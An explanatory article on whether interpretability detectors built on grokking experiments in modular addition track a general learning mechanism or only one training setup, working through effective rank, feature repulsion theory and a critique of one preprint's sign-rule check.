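# Does a neural network detector measure a shared mechanism or one training setup? Tests and examples from grokking

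## Detectors, signatures, mechanisms and settings

In research on how neural networks learn, a detector is a rule that computes a number from a network's weights, activations or gradients and reports a pattern, usually when the number crosses a threshold. Researchers build detectors because error rates reveal little about what changes inside a network during training. Two networks can reach the same error rate through different internal changes, and a network can reorganize internally for thousands of steps while its error rate barely moves. A detector that tracked these internal changes could warn researchers before the outputs changed, or identify afterwards what kind of change had occurred.

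Researchers usually develop a detector on one kind of network with one training recipe, and it works there. Its output may depend on the learning process, wherever that process occurs, or on how the process shows up under that one recipe. Most of the evidence on this question comes from very small networks trained on arithmetic, and much of it comes from preprints published in 2026.

### What goes into a training run

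Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, and training adjusts the weights. The units between input and output are called hidden units, and the value a hidden unit produces for a given input is its activation. The network computes this value by applying a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the unit's weighted sum. Without a nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. ReLU returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, and some theoretical work squares the sum.

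Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times a step size called the learning rate. AdamW also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. LayerNorm, which is optional, rescales the activations within a layer to a standard mean and spread, separately for each input. The random seed sets the starting weights, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much a result depends on chance.

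Two architectures recur in this literature. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain stack of layers. A transformer adds attention, an operation that moves information between positions in an input sequence.

### Grokking and modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalizes to held-out data only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. When they trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training they compared, and it more than halved the data a network needed relative to most of the alternatives.

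The standard task since then is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 96 and outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 97. For example, 60 and 50 give 13. There are $97^2 = 9{,}409$ possible pairs, and each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 is next to 6. In one run from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), a two-layer MLP trained on 1,882 of the pairs reached 100% training accuracy at step 1,000. Accuracy on the other 7,527 pairs stayed near 20% for thousands of steps and then crossed 99% at step 33,000. A table in the paper lists both events 1,000 steps later. Manir and Rupa call 20% "near chance", but guessing gives about 1%, so the network had already learned something that applied to pairs it hadn't seen. Three other seeds of the same configuration grokked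 at steps 22,000, 28,000 and 212,000, and a fourth did not grok within 400,000 steps.

Grokking is a convenient test bed because training takes little compute, the rise in held-out accuracy is large, and it can be assigned to a specific training step. This grokking step is the first step at which held-out accuracy passes a stated threshold. A detector's lead time is the number of steps from its alarm to the grokking step.

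For some of these networks, researchers also know what the trained weights compute. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo $P = 113$. Its first layer places each input on a circle, as the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. Later layers combine the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, through the identity

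$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and its sine counterpart, and then score every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which peaks when $c$ is the right remainder. The network does this at five frequencies $k$ at once and adds up the scores. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Grokking is a behaviour that more than one process can produce. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delayed generalisation in Gaussian processes and linear regression, models with no hidden units in which a circuit of this kind could form. The fact that a run groks is therefore weak evidence for any specific account of why it did.

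### Four terms

A mechanism is the process that produces the behaviour of interest, either during training or in the trained network. The circular arithmetic above is a mechanism in a trained network. A force that pushes similar hidden units apart while the weights are changing would be a mechanism in training.

A signature is a measurable pattern that accompanies a mechanism in at least one setting. A much-studied candidate in grokking is a fall in effective rank, a smooth count of how many directions carry most of a weight matrix. Any matrix acts along a set of independent directions, with strengths given by its singular values $\sigma_i$. Effective rank turns these into proportions and takes the exponential of their entropy:

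$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad ER = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If $k$ singular values of a matrix are equal and the rest are zero, its effective rank is exactly $k$. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, a preprint on modular arithmetic, tracked the effective rank of one matrix in small transformers from step 4,000 to the end of training. It fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15–23% in networks that memorized the training data without grokking. The fall was steepest about 900 steps after the grokking step, and imposing low rank from the start did not make grokking happen earlier, so they call compression a signature of grokking and reject it as the cause. By definition, a signature need not cause grokking or appear before it. A detector that waited for the steepest part of this fall would have a negative lead time.

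A detector is a rule that computes a statistic from a network and reports whether a signature is present. A setting is everything held fixed in a training run except the random seed: the task, the architecture, the activation function, the optimizer, the regularization (such as weight decay) and the numerical values that go with them.

### From mechanism to alarm

Several steps connect a mechanism to a detector's alarm. The mechanism shapes the activations, which, together with the loss, shape the weight updates. The researcher picks a statistic of the activations, updates or weights, computes it with some estimator, and compares the result with a threshold. Some detectors skip a step (one that reads activations directly doesn't need the weight updates), but the setting can alter the outcome at every remaining step.

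A training setting can determine whether a mechanism operates at all. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without regularization, whereas an MLP that Mehendale and Chopra trained with a squared-error loss grokked with zero weight decay. If the setting switches a mechanism off, a detector is right to report nothing. Problems arise when the mechanism operates and the setting changes only the signature it leaves.

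Networks that solve the same task can have quite different activations. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, about four frequencies carry 90% of the strength of the input layer's periodic pattern. Their MLP also solves modular addition with periodic units, but its pattern is spread across so many frequencies that it takes 45 of the 48 available to reach 99%. Each frequency needs its own sine and cosine directions, so a statistic that counts directions is low for the transformer and high for the MLP. Normalization also matters. In the single-author preprint *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found on a few seeds that adding only LayerNorm lowered the share of rank compression complete by the grokking step from 0.87 to 0.25.

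The activation function enters the weight updates through its derivative. Let a hidden unit have weights $w$, input $x$ and weighted sum $z = w \cdot x$, let $\phi$ be the activation function, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's activation. The chain rule gives the gradient for the unit's weights as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,\phi'(z)\,x.$$

For the square, $\phi'(z) = 2z$. For ReLU, it is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. Suppose three units have sums of 3, 0.5 and −2, and $g$ and $x$ are the same for all of them. The square multiplies their gradients by 6, 1 and −4, and ReLU multiplies them by 1, 1 and 0. The weights therefore move in different patterns under the two activations, which affects a detector that reads weight updates. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, another single-author preprint, Xu (2026) attributes one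 detector's failure with ReLU to $\phi'(z)$. The detector raised its alarm in 15 of 15 grokking runs with the square and in 0 of 15 with ReLU, although direct checks found the mechanism under both.

Optimizers affect the same link, sometimes through constants that get little attention. AdamW adds a tiny number $\epsilon$ to the quantity it divides by, to avoid division by zero. Late in training, gradients can become so small that $\epsilon$ dominates that sum and in effect sets the learning rate. Mehendale and Chopra took three MLPs that had already grokked and trained them from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different values of $\epsilon$. Effective rank started at 115.1 and ended at 117.8 with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, 104.8 with $10^{-8}$ and 94.7 with $10^{-9}$. A test for a late fall in rank would therefore have found one only with the two smaller values of $\epsilon$, a constant that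 most papers leave at its default.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from causal inference to distinguish an estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, from an estimator, a procedure that approximates it from data. The question "How many directions does this matrix use?" describes its estimand only loosely, so more than one formula can answer it. Truong's version of effective rank squares the singular values before turning them into proportions, while Mehendale and Chopra's does not. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the squared version gives 1.38 and the unsquared version gives 1.75. Neither is wrong, but a cut-off tuned on one means little for the other. The maximum value also depends on the shape of the matrix (97 for a matrix with 97 rows, 128 for one with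 128), so even the same formula has a different scale in a different architecture.

Detector thresholds depend on the setting because researchers tune them on the runs they have. Mehendale and Chopra tested an alarm that fired when a measure of periodicity in the weights rose three standard deviations above its early baseline. In the MLP, the alarm fired at the end of whatever baseline window they chose, so the choice of window determined its date. The date of grokking also depends on a threshold. Truong uses 90% held-out accuracy, Mehendale and Chopra use 95%, and Manir and Rupa use 99%. When accuracy climbs slowly, that choice alone can lengthen a detector's lead time or eliminate it.

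### Two readings of the same alarm

Write the detector's output as a function of two things:

$$R = f(M, s),$$

where $M$ is 1 if the mechanism operates and 0 if it does not, $s$ is the setting, and $R$ is 1 if the signature appears. Fix a range of settings $S$. On the mechanism-general reading, $f(M, s) = M$ for every $s$ in $S$: the signature appears wherever the mechanism operates and nowhere else. The setting-specific reading denies this for at least one setting in $S$. Either the mechanism operates there without the signature, or the signature appears there without the mechanism. (Real detectors make occasional errors, so in practice "appears" means "appears in nearly all seeds".)

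Suppose all the data come from one setting, $s_0$. A researcher has trained 15 networks with the mechanism and 15 without, and the detector has flagged exactly the 15 that have it. Both readings predict this result with certainty, because they agree about $s_0$ and differ only about settings in which nobody has trained a network. The ratio of their likelihoods is therefore 1, and another thousand seeds would not change it. Extra seeds do increase confidence about $f(1, s_0)$ and $f(0, s_0)$, which is easy to mistake for confidence about $f$ as a whole. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about the sentiment and topic of a text. If the two always change together in the data, no analysis can test whether they vary independently. The readings form what they call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available observations cannot distinguish, and only data from a different setting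 can separate them.

Brain imaging has a long-running version of this problem under the name of reverse inference, the step from a pattern of brain activity back to the mental process behind it. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* writes the inference out with Bayes' theorem and adds that the mental process is always conditional on the task. In the present notation, with the setting in the place of the task,

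$$P(M \mid R, s) = \frac{P(R \mid M, s)\,P(M \mid s)}{P(R \mid s)}.$$

A hypothetical example shows how much the meaning of an alarm can depend on $s$. Suppose half of all runs contain the mechanism, and the detector raises an alarm in 95% of those runs and 5% of the others. A run that raises an alarm then has a 95% chance of containing the mechanism. If, in another setting, weight decay alone produces the signature in 60% of the runs without the mechanism and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 61%.

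### The four combinations

Any single run, or any batch of seeds in one setting, falls into one of four cells.

| | Signature present | Signature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism operating | Both readings predict this in the original setting. In a new setting it extends the range over which generality has support. | The signature is not general over any range that includes this setting. A missing alarm here says nothing about the mechanism. |
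| Mechanism not operating | Something else produces the signature here. An alarm is poor evidence of the mechanism. | Both readings predict this in the original setting. It shows that the detector does not raise its alarm in every run. |

A detector based on effective rank can produce both false alarms and missed detections. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, which leaves about 2% of each weight's initial value by step 4,000. That shrinkage alone lowers effective rank to roughly 60% of its initial value, both in networks that will grok and in networks that never do. A detector with a threshold at 70% would trigger in both. It would miss the grokked MLPs with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, whose effective rank rose slightly.

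A signature can also appear without its mechanism outside grokking. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* states that inferring anxiety from a pattern in a brain scan is valid only if the pattern is specific to anxiety. In language models, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's frequency when the property is its part of speech.

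Assigning a run to a row of the table requires evidence about the mechanism that does not come from the detector. Knowing whether the network grokked is not enough. A network can grok by some other mechanism, which would put a run without an alarm in the bottom row, where it counts as a correct result. A network can also contain the mechanism before it groks. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular arithmetic forms before held-out accuracy jumps. Mehendale and Chopra's periodicity alarm went off in all seven of their transformers that did not grok within 25,000 steps, but some of those arguably held a partly formed solution. The alarm also went off in all five MLPs that they trained on randomly shuffled answers. Those five are stronger evidence that the alarm lacks specificity, because there was no rule to learn.

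### General over what range?

A claim that a signature is general can be tested only if it specifies a range of settings. No finite set of experiments can cover every architecture and every value of weight decay, while any detector that works at all is general over the single setting in which it works. Useful claims cover a range in between, such as "the square, ReLU and GELU activations, in two-layer networks on modular addition, with weight decay between these two values". A counterexample inside that range refutes the claim, and one outside it limits how far the range can be extended.

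Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Each network studied is one member of a population, which Trott describes by architecture, initial parameters and training data. To extend a finding from one member to the rest, researchers need an argument that specifies what counts as the same mechanism in two networks. Trott lists five possible criteria: the components perform the same function, sit at similar positions, emerge at similar points in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Two transformers that add on circles at different frequencies match in function but differ in their weights. A researcher who requires matching weights would say the second network lacks the first one's mechanism, and would move its runs to the bottom row of the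 table.

A setting-specific detector can still be useful. An engineer who trains hundreds of networks with one architecture, one optimizer and one activation function only needs a detector that is reliable across seeds in that setting. Xu's detector meets that need for networks with the square activation, at the weight decay and measuring window for which Xu reports the 15 alarms. But the engineer needs to know the detector's limits, because after a switch to ReLU it will raise no alarm whether or not the mechanism is operating.

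## Evidence from theory: feature repulsion and the detector that failed under ReLU

Xu's detector raises no alarm in ReLU networks. This is a missed detection if the mechanism operates under ReLU and a correct result if it doesn't. More runs of the detector can't settle which, but a theory might. If someone derives a mechanism from the equations of training without assuming a particular activation function, we have reason to expect it under all of them. The same equations may also show at which step the activation function changes what a detector measures. Xu builds on such a theory, in which hidden units with similar activations push one another apart.

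### A two-layer network in three stages

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses a network with a single hidden layer. The rows of a matrix $X$ hold the $n$ training examples, $W$ holds the weights of the $K$ hidden units, $V$ holds the output weights, and the network's predictions are

$$\hat Y = \phi(XW)\,V,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. Training reduces the squared error between $\hat Y$ and the right answers, with weight decay $\eta$. Let $F$ be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per example and one column $f_j$ per hidden unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Let $Y$ be the right answers, centred in the same way. Two hidden units are similar if their columns point in nearly the same direction, which means that they respond to the same examples.

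The first stage is lazy learning. The hidden weights barely move from their random starting values, and the output layer fits the training data with whatever random features the hidden layer happens to supply. Training accuracy becomes high although the network has learned nothing about addition. If the output layer settles completely, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, $V = BF^\top Y$, with

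$$B = (F^\top F + \eta I)^{-1}.$$

The gradient that reaches the hidden activations is then

$$G = P\,Y Y^\top F B, \qquad P = I - FBF^\top = \eta\,(FF^\top + \eta I)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying by $P$ keeps the part of the answers that the regression leaves unexplained. Because of the factor $\eta$, this gradient vanishes without weight decay, and the hidden layer stops learning. Tian treats weight decay as sufficient for the later stages but not necessary. Small starting weights or a large learning rate can give the hidden layer a useful gradient before the output layer settles.

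The second stage is independent feature learning. While the hidden weights are close to random and $K$ is large, $F^\top F$ is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, and so is $B$. Column $j$ of $G$ then depends only on $f_j$, so each unit learns independently of the others. Tian proves that each unit's weights follow the gradient of an energy function, $\tfrac12\lVert Y^\top\phi(Xw_j)\rVert^2$, which is large when the unit's activation varies with the right answer. For modular addition with the square activation, the local maxima of this function are single-frequency waves, the same components that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer.

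In the third stage, interactive feature learning, some units have become similar, $B$ has sizeable off-diagonal entries, and the gradient for one unit depends on what the others have learned. Theorem 6 describes this dependence.

### How similar units repel

The smallest case has two hidden units. Suppose their columns $f_1$ and $f_2$ have length 1 and inner product 0.8, and $\eta = 0.1$. Then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.21-0.64}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1.1\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.93 & -1.40\\ -1.40 & 1.93\end{pmatrix}.$$

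The gradient contains the product $FB$, whose first column is $1.93f_1 - 1.40f_2$. The negative entry subtracts the second unit's activation from the first unit's learning signal, and vice versa. Multiplying by $B$ changes the cosine between the two columns from 0.8 to −0.63. $B$ divides what the units share, $f_1+f_2$, by 1.9 and what distinguishes them, $f_1-f_2$, by 0.3, so the difference grows by a factor of about six relative to the shared part. Two identical units would have no difference to amplify and would receive the same gradient.

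With more units, Theorem 6 gives the sign of each off-diagonal entry:

$$\operatorname{sgn}(B_{jl}) = -\operatorname{sgn}\big(f_j^\top P_{-jl}\, f_l\big).$$

Here $P_{-jl}$ is $P$ computed without columns $j$ and $l$ of $F$. The quantity in brackets is a residual similarity, which measures how similar the two units remain after a regression on all the other units. In the two-unit case there are no other units, so the residual similarity is 0.8 and the entry is negative.

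Tian summarizes the theorem as saying that similar features repel. This is usually true, but not always, because raw similarity and residual similarity can have opposite signs. Suppose two units have an inner product of 0.2 and a third unit has an inner product of 0.7 with each of them. With $\eta = 0.1$, the residual similarity of the first two is $0.2 - 0.7^2/1.1 \approx -0.25$, and their entry in $B$ is +0.67. So $B$ adds the activation of each of these two units to the other's learning signal, even though they are mildly similar.

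### The detector under the square activation

Xu repeated Tian's modular addition experiment with the numbers 0 to 70, 2,048 hidden units, and 2,016 of the 5,041 possible pairs as training data. Xu used the Adam optimizer, a close relative of AdamW, and trained fifteen seeds with a weight decay of 0.0002 and the same fifteen without weight decay as controls. With weight decay, training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test accuracy passed 50% at a median epoch of 102 and passed 99% around epoch 139. In the controls, test accuracy never passed 50%.

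The detector measures how the hidden weights have moved recently. At each epoch, Xu takes the last 20 changes in $W$ as the columns of a matrix $\Delta$ and computes the eigenvalues $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $\Delta^\top\Delta$. These are the squares of the singular values of $\Delta$, so their ratios look larger than those of the singular values themselves. If all 20 changes lie along two directions, $\sigma_3$ is close to zero and $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ is very large. The alarm goes off at the first epoch, from epoch 100 onwards, when $\log(\sigma_2/\sigma_3)$ has risen by an average of more than 0.04 per epoch over the preceding 25 epochs. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio has grown by a factor of more than 2.7 over those 25 epochs.

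The idea was that repulsion would consolidate redundant units into a few surviving directions, and that the weight updates would then occupy only those directions. In an earlier preprint, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) similarly proposed that transformer training stays on a low-dimensional subspace before grokking, based partly on a measure called the commutator defect.

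With the square activation, the alarm went off in all 15 runs with weight decay, at a median epoch of 174, and in none of the controls. With only 15 runs, the true rate could still be near 80%. Between epochs 200 and 400, the median $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ was about 300 with weight decay and 1.31 without, a 229-fold difference.

The alarm came a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%, a lead time of −35. It gives no advance warning of grokking, but it can confirm that something happened inside a network that has already grokked.

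Xu's term "rank-2" for this pattern could also mislead, because almost all of the movement is along a single direction in the one seed for which the preprint lists the eigenvalues. At epoch 300, $\sigma_1$ was 0.73, $\sigma_2$ was 0.0026 and $\sigma_3$ was 0.0000084, so the first was about 280 times the second. The detector responds to the second direction, which is far weaker than the first but stands out from the rest.

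The choice of control makes the result harder to interpret. In the same seed without weight decay, $\sigma_1$ fell from 4.9 at epoch 25 to 0.00096 at epoch 300. The hidden weights had practically stopped moving, and Xu describes what remained as numerical noise. Noise has no preferred direction, so it would give a ratio near 1 on its own. The test therefore compares networks whose weights are still moving in an orderly way with networks whose weights have practically stopped, and any statistic sensitive to that difference would separate them, with or without repulsion. A more informative control would keep the weight decay and prevent grokking another way, such as by using too little training data. The closest control in the preprint is five runs with a weight decay of 0.00001 that had not grokked by epoch 600. Their median late ratio was 1.8, which is some evidence for the detector, although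 weights under so small a decay may also have been moving very little.

### The window, the weight decay and a second detector

Xu varied the number of recent updates that the detector reads, with three seeds per condition:

| Window (epochs) | Alarms with weight decay | Alarms without | Late $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ with | Late $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 3 (epochs 144–153) | 3 of 3 (179–263) | 408 | 8.0 |
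| 10 | 1 of 3 (347) | 3 of 3 (263–278) | 64 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 (173–174) | 0 of 3 | 285 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 3 of 3 (180) | 0 of 3 | 140 | 1.2 |

With a window of 10, the alarm goes off in every control and misses two of the three networks that grok. Xu attributes this to the length of the transition, about 25 epochs, and argues that the window must be longer than that to average out noise. But a window of 20 works even though it is shorter than the transition, so this argument doesn't fully explain why the window matters.

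The short windows also give the clearest version of the rank-2 pattern. At 10 epochs or fewer, $\sigma_3$, $\sigma_4$ and $\sigma_5$ all fall to about $10^{-5}$. At 30 epochs they decline in steps, to roughly $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. Weights that follow any smooth, slightly curved path would also be expected to produce a stepwise decline, because a short stretch of such a path is close to a straight line plus a small correction for curvature, then a smaller one, and so on. Xu's experiments don't rule out this explanation, under which the detector would measure how smoothly the weights are moving.

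The late ratio separates the two conditions at all four window lengths, even where the alarm fails. A cut-off at 20 would have made no errors in the table, but it would have failed when weight decay changed. In a second sweep, with five seeds per value and 600 epochs, all 20 networks grokked, yet the median late ratio was 1,949 at a weight decay of 0.00005, 14.3 at 0.0001, 6.8 at 0.0002 and 20.4 at 0.0005.

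The 6.8 is puzzling because it comes from the same weight decay as the main experiment, where the median was about 300 and the lowest of the 15 seeds had 168. Xu doesn't comment on the difference. The main experiment averaged over epochs 200 to 400, and the runs in the sweep were 200 epochs longer, so the ratio may fall again after epoch 400 and the sweep may have used those later epochs. If so, the 229-fold separation is temporary. Otherwise, there may be an error or an unreported difference in procedure. Either way, the 229-fold figure is not a stable property of grokked networks in this setting.

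The sweep also bears on the theory's prediction that the time to grok should be inversely proportional to weight decay. Xu extended a single run with a weight decay of 0.00001 to 2,000 epochs. It passed 99% test accuracy at epoch 1,527, compared with an extrapolated 2,000, which Xu counts as confirmation. The time to 50% accuracy suggests a looser relation. Raising weight decay twentyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0002, shortened that time by a factor of about 11, from 1,094 epochs to 101, and raising it further to 0.0005 made no difference.

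A second detector in the preprint looked much more useful at first. In the lazy stage, when the hidden weights are random, Tian's theory predicts that every training example should be equally similar to every other. The detector, a level metric, measures the departure from that pattern, and Xu set its threshold at 0.075. In the main experiment, it crossed the threshold in all 15 networks that grokked, at a median of epoch 17, about 84 epochs before test accuracy passed 50%. No control got above 0.0645. In the weight-decay sweep, it crossed the threshold before grokking in all 20 runs.

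Xu then applied it to 60 runs with three sizes of number table (41, 71 and 127) and four training fractions between 10% and 50%. The alarm went off in all of them, including every combination that failed to grok, and nearly always between about epochs 11 and 25. In the ReLU networks it went off at epoch 0, before any training, because random ReLU activations don't fit the expected pattern. Xu concludes that the level metric marks the start of feature learning, which is necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

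With only the first set of controls, the level metric scored perfectly and appeared to be a specific early-warning signal. Those controls had no weight decay, which stopped all feature learning, so they couldn't show whether the metric detected grokking or any change in the hidden layer. The $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ detector has passed the same first test, but Xu reports no results for it on the 60 runs.

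### ReLU, and the derivative of the activation function

With ReLU and the same weight decay, networks took longer to grok. Test accuracy reached 99% at a median of epoch 530, so Xu trained them for 800 epochs. The $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ alarm did not go off in any of the 15 networks, and the separation between runs with and without weight decay shrank from 229 times to 1.4 times. The first eigenvalue was far larger than the rest throughout training, and $\sigma_2$ to $\sigma_5$ were about equal. The alarm looks for a rise within 25 epochs, a window tuned on faster networks, but a slower rise is unlikely to fully explain the failure because the ratio hardly rose.

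The theory does suggest a reason. In Tian's equations, the weights of unit $j$ change according to

$$\dot w_j = X^\top D_j\, g_j, \qquad D_j = \operatorname{diag}\big(\phi'(Xw_j)\big),$$

where $g_j$ is column $j$ of the gradient $G$. This is the chain rule from the previous section, added up over all training examples. The matrix $B$ sits inside $g_j$ and depends on the activation function only through $F$, the activations themselves. The derivative $\phi'$ appears afterwards, in $D_j$. Two networks with the same $F$ would have the same $B$ and the same pattern of repulsion in their activations, but if their activation functions had different derivatives, their weights would move differently.

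Under ReLU, for instance, repulsion may push a unit to change its response to an example on which it is inactive, but that part of the signal never reaches the weights.

Xu links the difference to another of Tian's results, Theorem 5, on what a hidden unit learns when all the training examples share one right answer and some pairs are more frequent than others. Let $p_g$ be the frequency of pair $g$ and $s_g$ the weighted sum that the unit produces for it. The best unit maximizes

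$$\sum_g p_g\,\phi(s_g) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g s_g^2 \le 2.$$

The solution depends on how $\phi'(s)/s$ behaves as $s$ grows. For the square, this ratio is constant and the unit responds only to the most frequent pair, which Tian calls focused memorization. For ReLU, the ratio falls as $1/s$ and the unit responds to every pair in proportion to its frequency, which is spreading memorization. With three pairs of frequency 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted sums are 1.41, 0 and 0 under the square and 1.15, 0.69 and 0.46 under ReLU. Tanh, the sigmoid and SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also lead to spreading.

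Xu's explanation is that repulsion can consolidate two directions when features are focused, but none beyond the first when they are spread out. This is plausible as an analogy but doesn't follow from the theorem. The training sets in the experiment mix pairs with different answers, and no pair is more frequent than another if each appears once. The theorem describes networks that end up memorizing, whereas these networks generalized almost perfectly. Tian also distinguishes this kind of memorization from the kind that precedes grokking, which comes from an output layer fitted to random features. The number two doesn't follow from the theorem either. The experiment compares only one activation function from each class, so the result could equally reflect another difference between them, such as the square giving a sum and its negative the same output.

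It follows from calculus alone that $\phi'$ enters the weight updates but not $B$. This explains how a detector based on updates could fail while repulsion continued. Whether repulsion did continue under ReLU needs separate evidence.

### Checking the sign rule

Xu's evidence is a direct check of Theorem 6. At several points in training, Xu computed $B$, picked the 200 most similar pairs of hidden units, and counted how often the sign of $B_{jl}$ was the opposite of the sign of the residual similarity. Leaving out a different pair of columns each time would have required a new matrix $P_{-jl}$ for every pair, so the check used the full matrix $P$ for all of them. For the square, the medians over five seeds were:

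| Epoch | 50 | 100 | 175 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.955 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| Median similarity of the 200 pairs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

For ReLU, with a single seed, agreement rose from 0.91 at epoch 100 to 0.995 at epoch 300, and by epoch 500 all 200 pairs followed the rule. Xu concludes that repulsion is "activation-general" and that only its trace in the weight updates is specific to the square activation. Of the four combinations above, the ReLU runs therefore fit the one where the mechanism operates but the signature is absent.

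Xu also interprets the rise in agreement under the square activation as the point when repulsion becomes observable, and notes that it coincides with the detector's alarm at epoch 174. But there is no checkpoint between epochs 100 and 175, so agreement could have passed 0.95 at any point in that interval. The preprint states that every seed had passed 0.95 by epoch 175, but its table gives 0.945 for the lowest seed.

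There is a more basic difficulty, which neither paper raises and which takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula that Xu uses to compute $B$, gives

$$B = \frac1\eta I - \frac1\eta F^\top (FF^\top+\eta I)^{-1}F.$$

(The preprint prints $1/\eta^2$ in the second term, a slip that would change the size of the off-diagonal entries and not their signs.) Since $P = \eta(FF^\top+\eta I)^{-1}$, the second term equals $F^\top P F/\eta^2$. For any two different units, therefore,

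$$f_j^\top P f_l = -\eta^2 B_{jl}.$$

One of the two quantities whose signs Xu compared is a negative multiple of the other, so their signs must be opposite for every matrix $F$ and every positive $\eta$, except where entries are exactly zero. A matrix of random numbers satisfies the rule, and so does an untrained network. Agreement could fall below 100% only because of rounding or a difference between the code and the formula.

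Computing the residual similarity exactly, as in Theorem 6, would not have helped. Tian's proof rearranges $F^\top F + \eta I$ so that the two chosen units come first, then inverts the matrix in blocks. If $\beta$ is the residual similarity and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are $\eta$ plus each unit's residual similarity to itself, the result is

$$B_{jl} = \frac{-\beta}{\alpha\gamma - \beta^2}.$$

The denominator is the determinant of a positive definite matrix, so it is positive whenever $\eta$ is. The proof makes no use of the activation function, the task or anything that happens in training. (Tian discloses having used language models extensively to develop proofs, with many errors to correct along the way, but this one is short enough to check by hand.)

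Combining the two formulas shows that $f_j^\top P f_l$ always has the same sign as the exact residual similarity. Xu justified the substitution by checking ten pairs and found that the signs matched in all ten, but the magnitudes were very different. Both results were inevitable. In the two-unit example, the exact value is 0.8 and the substitute is 0.014.

The figures in the table therefore point to an error in the calculation, since 13.5% of pairs at epoch 50 broke a rule that can't be broken. The entries may have been too close to zero. With $\eta = 0.0002$, the substitute can't exceed 0.0001 in size, and for many pairs it may be far smaller. As two units become nearly identical, $B_{jl}$ approaches its most negative possible value, −2,500, where a small numerical error can't flip the sign. This would explain why agreement rose with similarity, and why the score was perfect under ReLU,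 where the 200 pairs had a median similarity of 1.00 by the last checkpoint. But Xu computed the inverse in double precision, so this many rounding errors would be surprising. A mismatch in the code, such as centring the activations on only one side of the comparison, is also possible.

A check of a mechanism has to be able to fail when the mechanism is absent, but this one would have passed even in networks that never grok. Xu's runs without weight decay could not have exposed the problem, because $B$ doesn't exist when $\eta = 0$. This is because $F$ has 2,048 columns but at most 2,015 independent directions after centring. Substituting a positive $\eta$ into the formula would have made $B$ computable for those runs, and the rule would have held again.

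### What would show that repulsion matters under ReLU

The theorem still holds. If the output layer is at its ridge solution, the gradient contains $B$ under any activation function, and the signs of $B$'s entries follow the rule throughout training. Repulsion is general by construction, but only in this limited sense. We don't yet know whether it is strong enough to affect what a ReLU network learns. Until we do, the runs without an alarm could belong to either row of the table of four combinations.

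A useful test would compare the gradient that reaches the hidden layer with the formula $PYY^\top FB$. The formula assumes that the output layer has settled, but both layers train at once. Xu suggests that the output layer's convergence may explain the timing of the level metric, but hasn't verified this.

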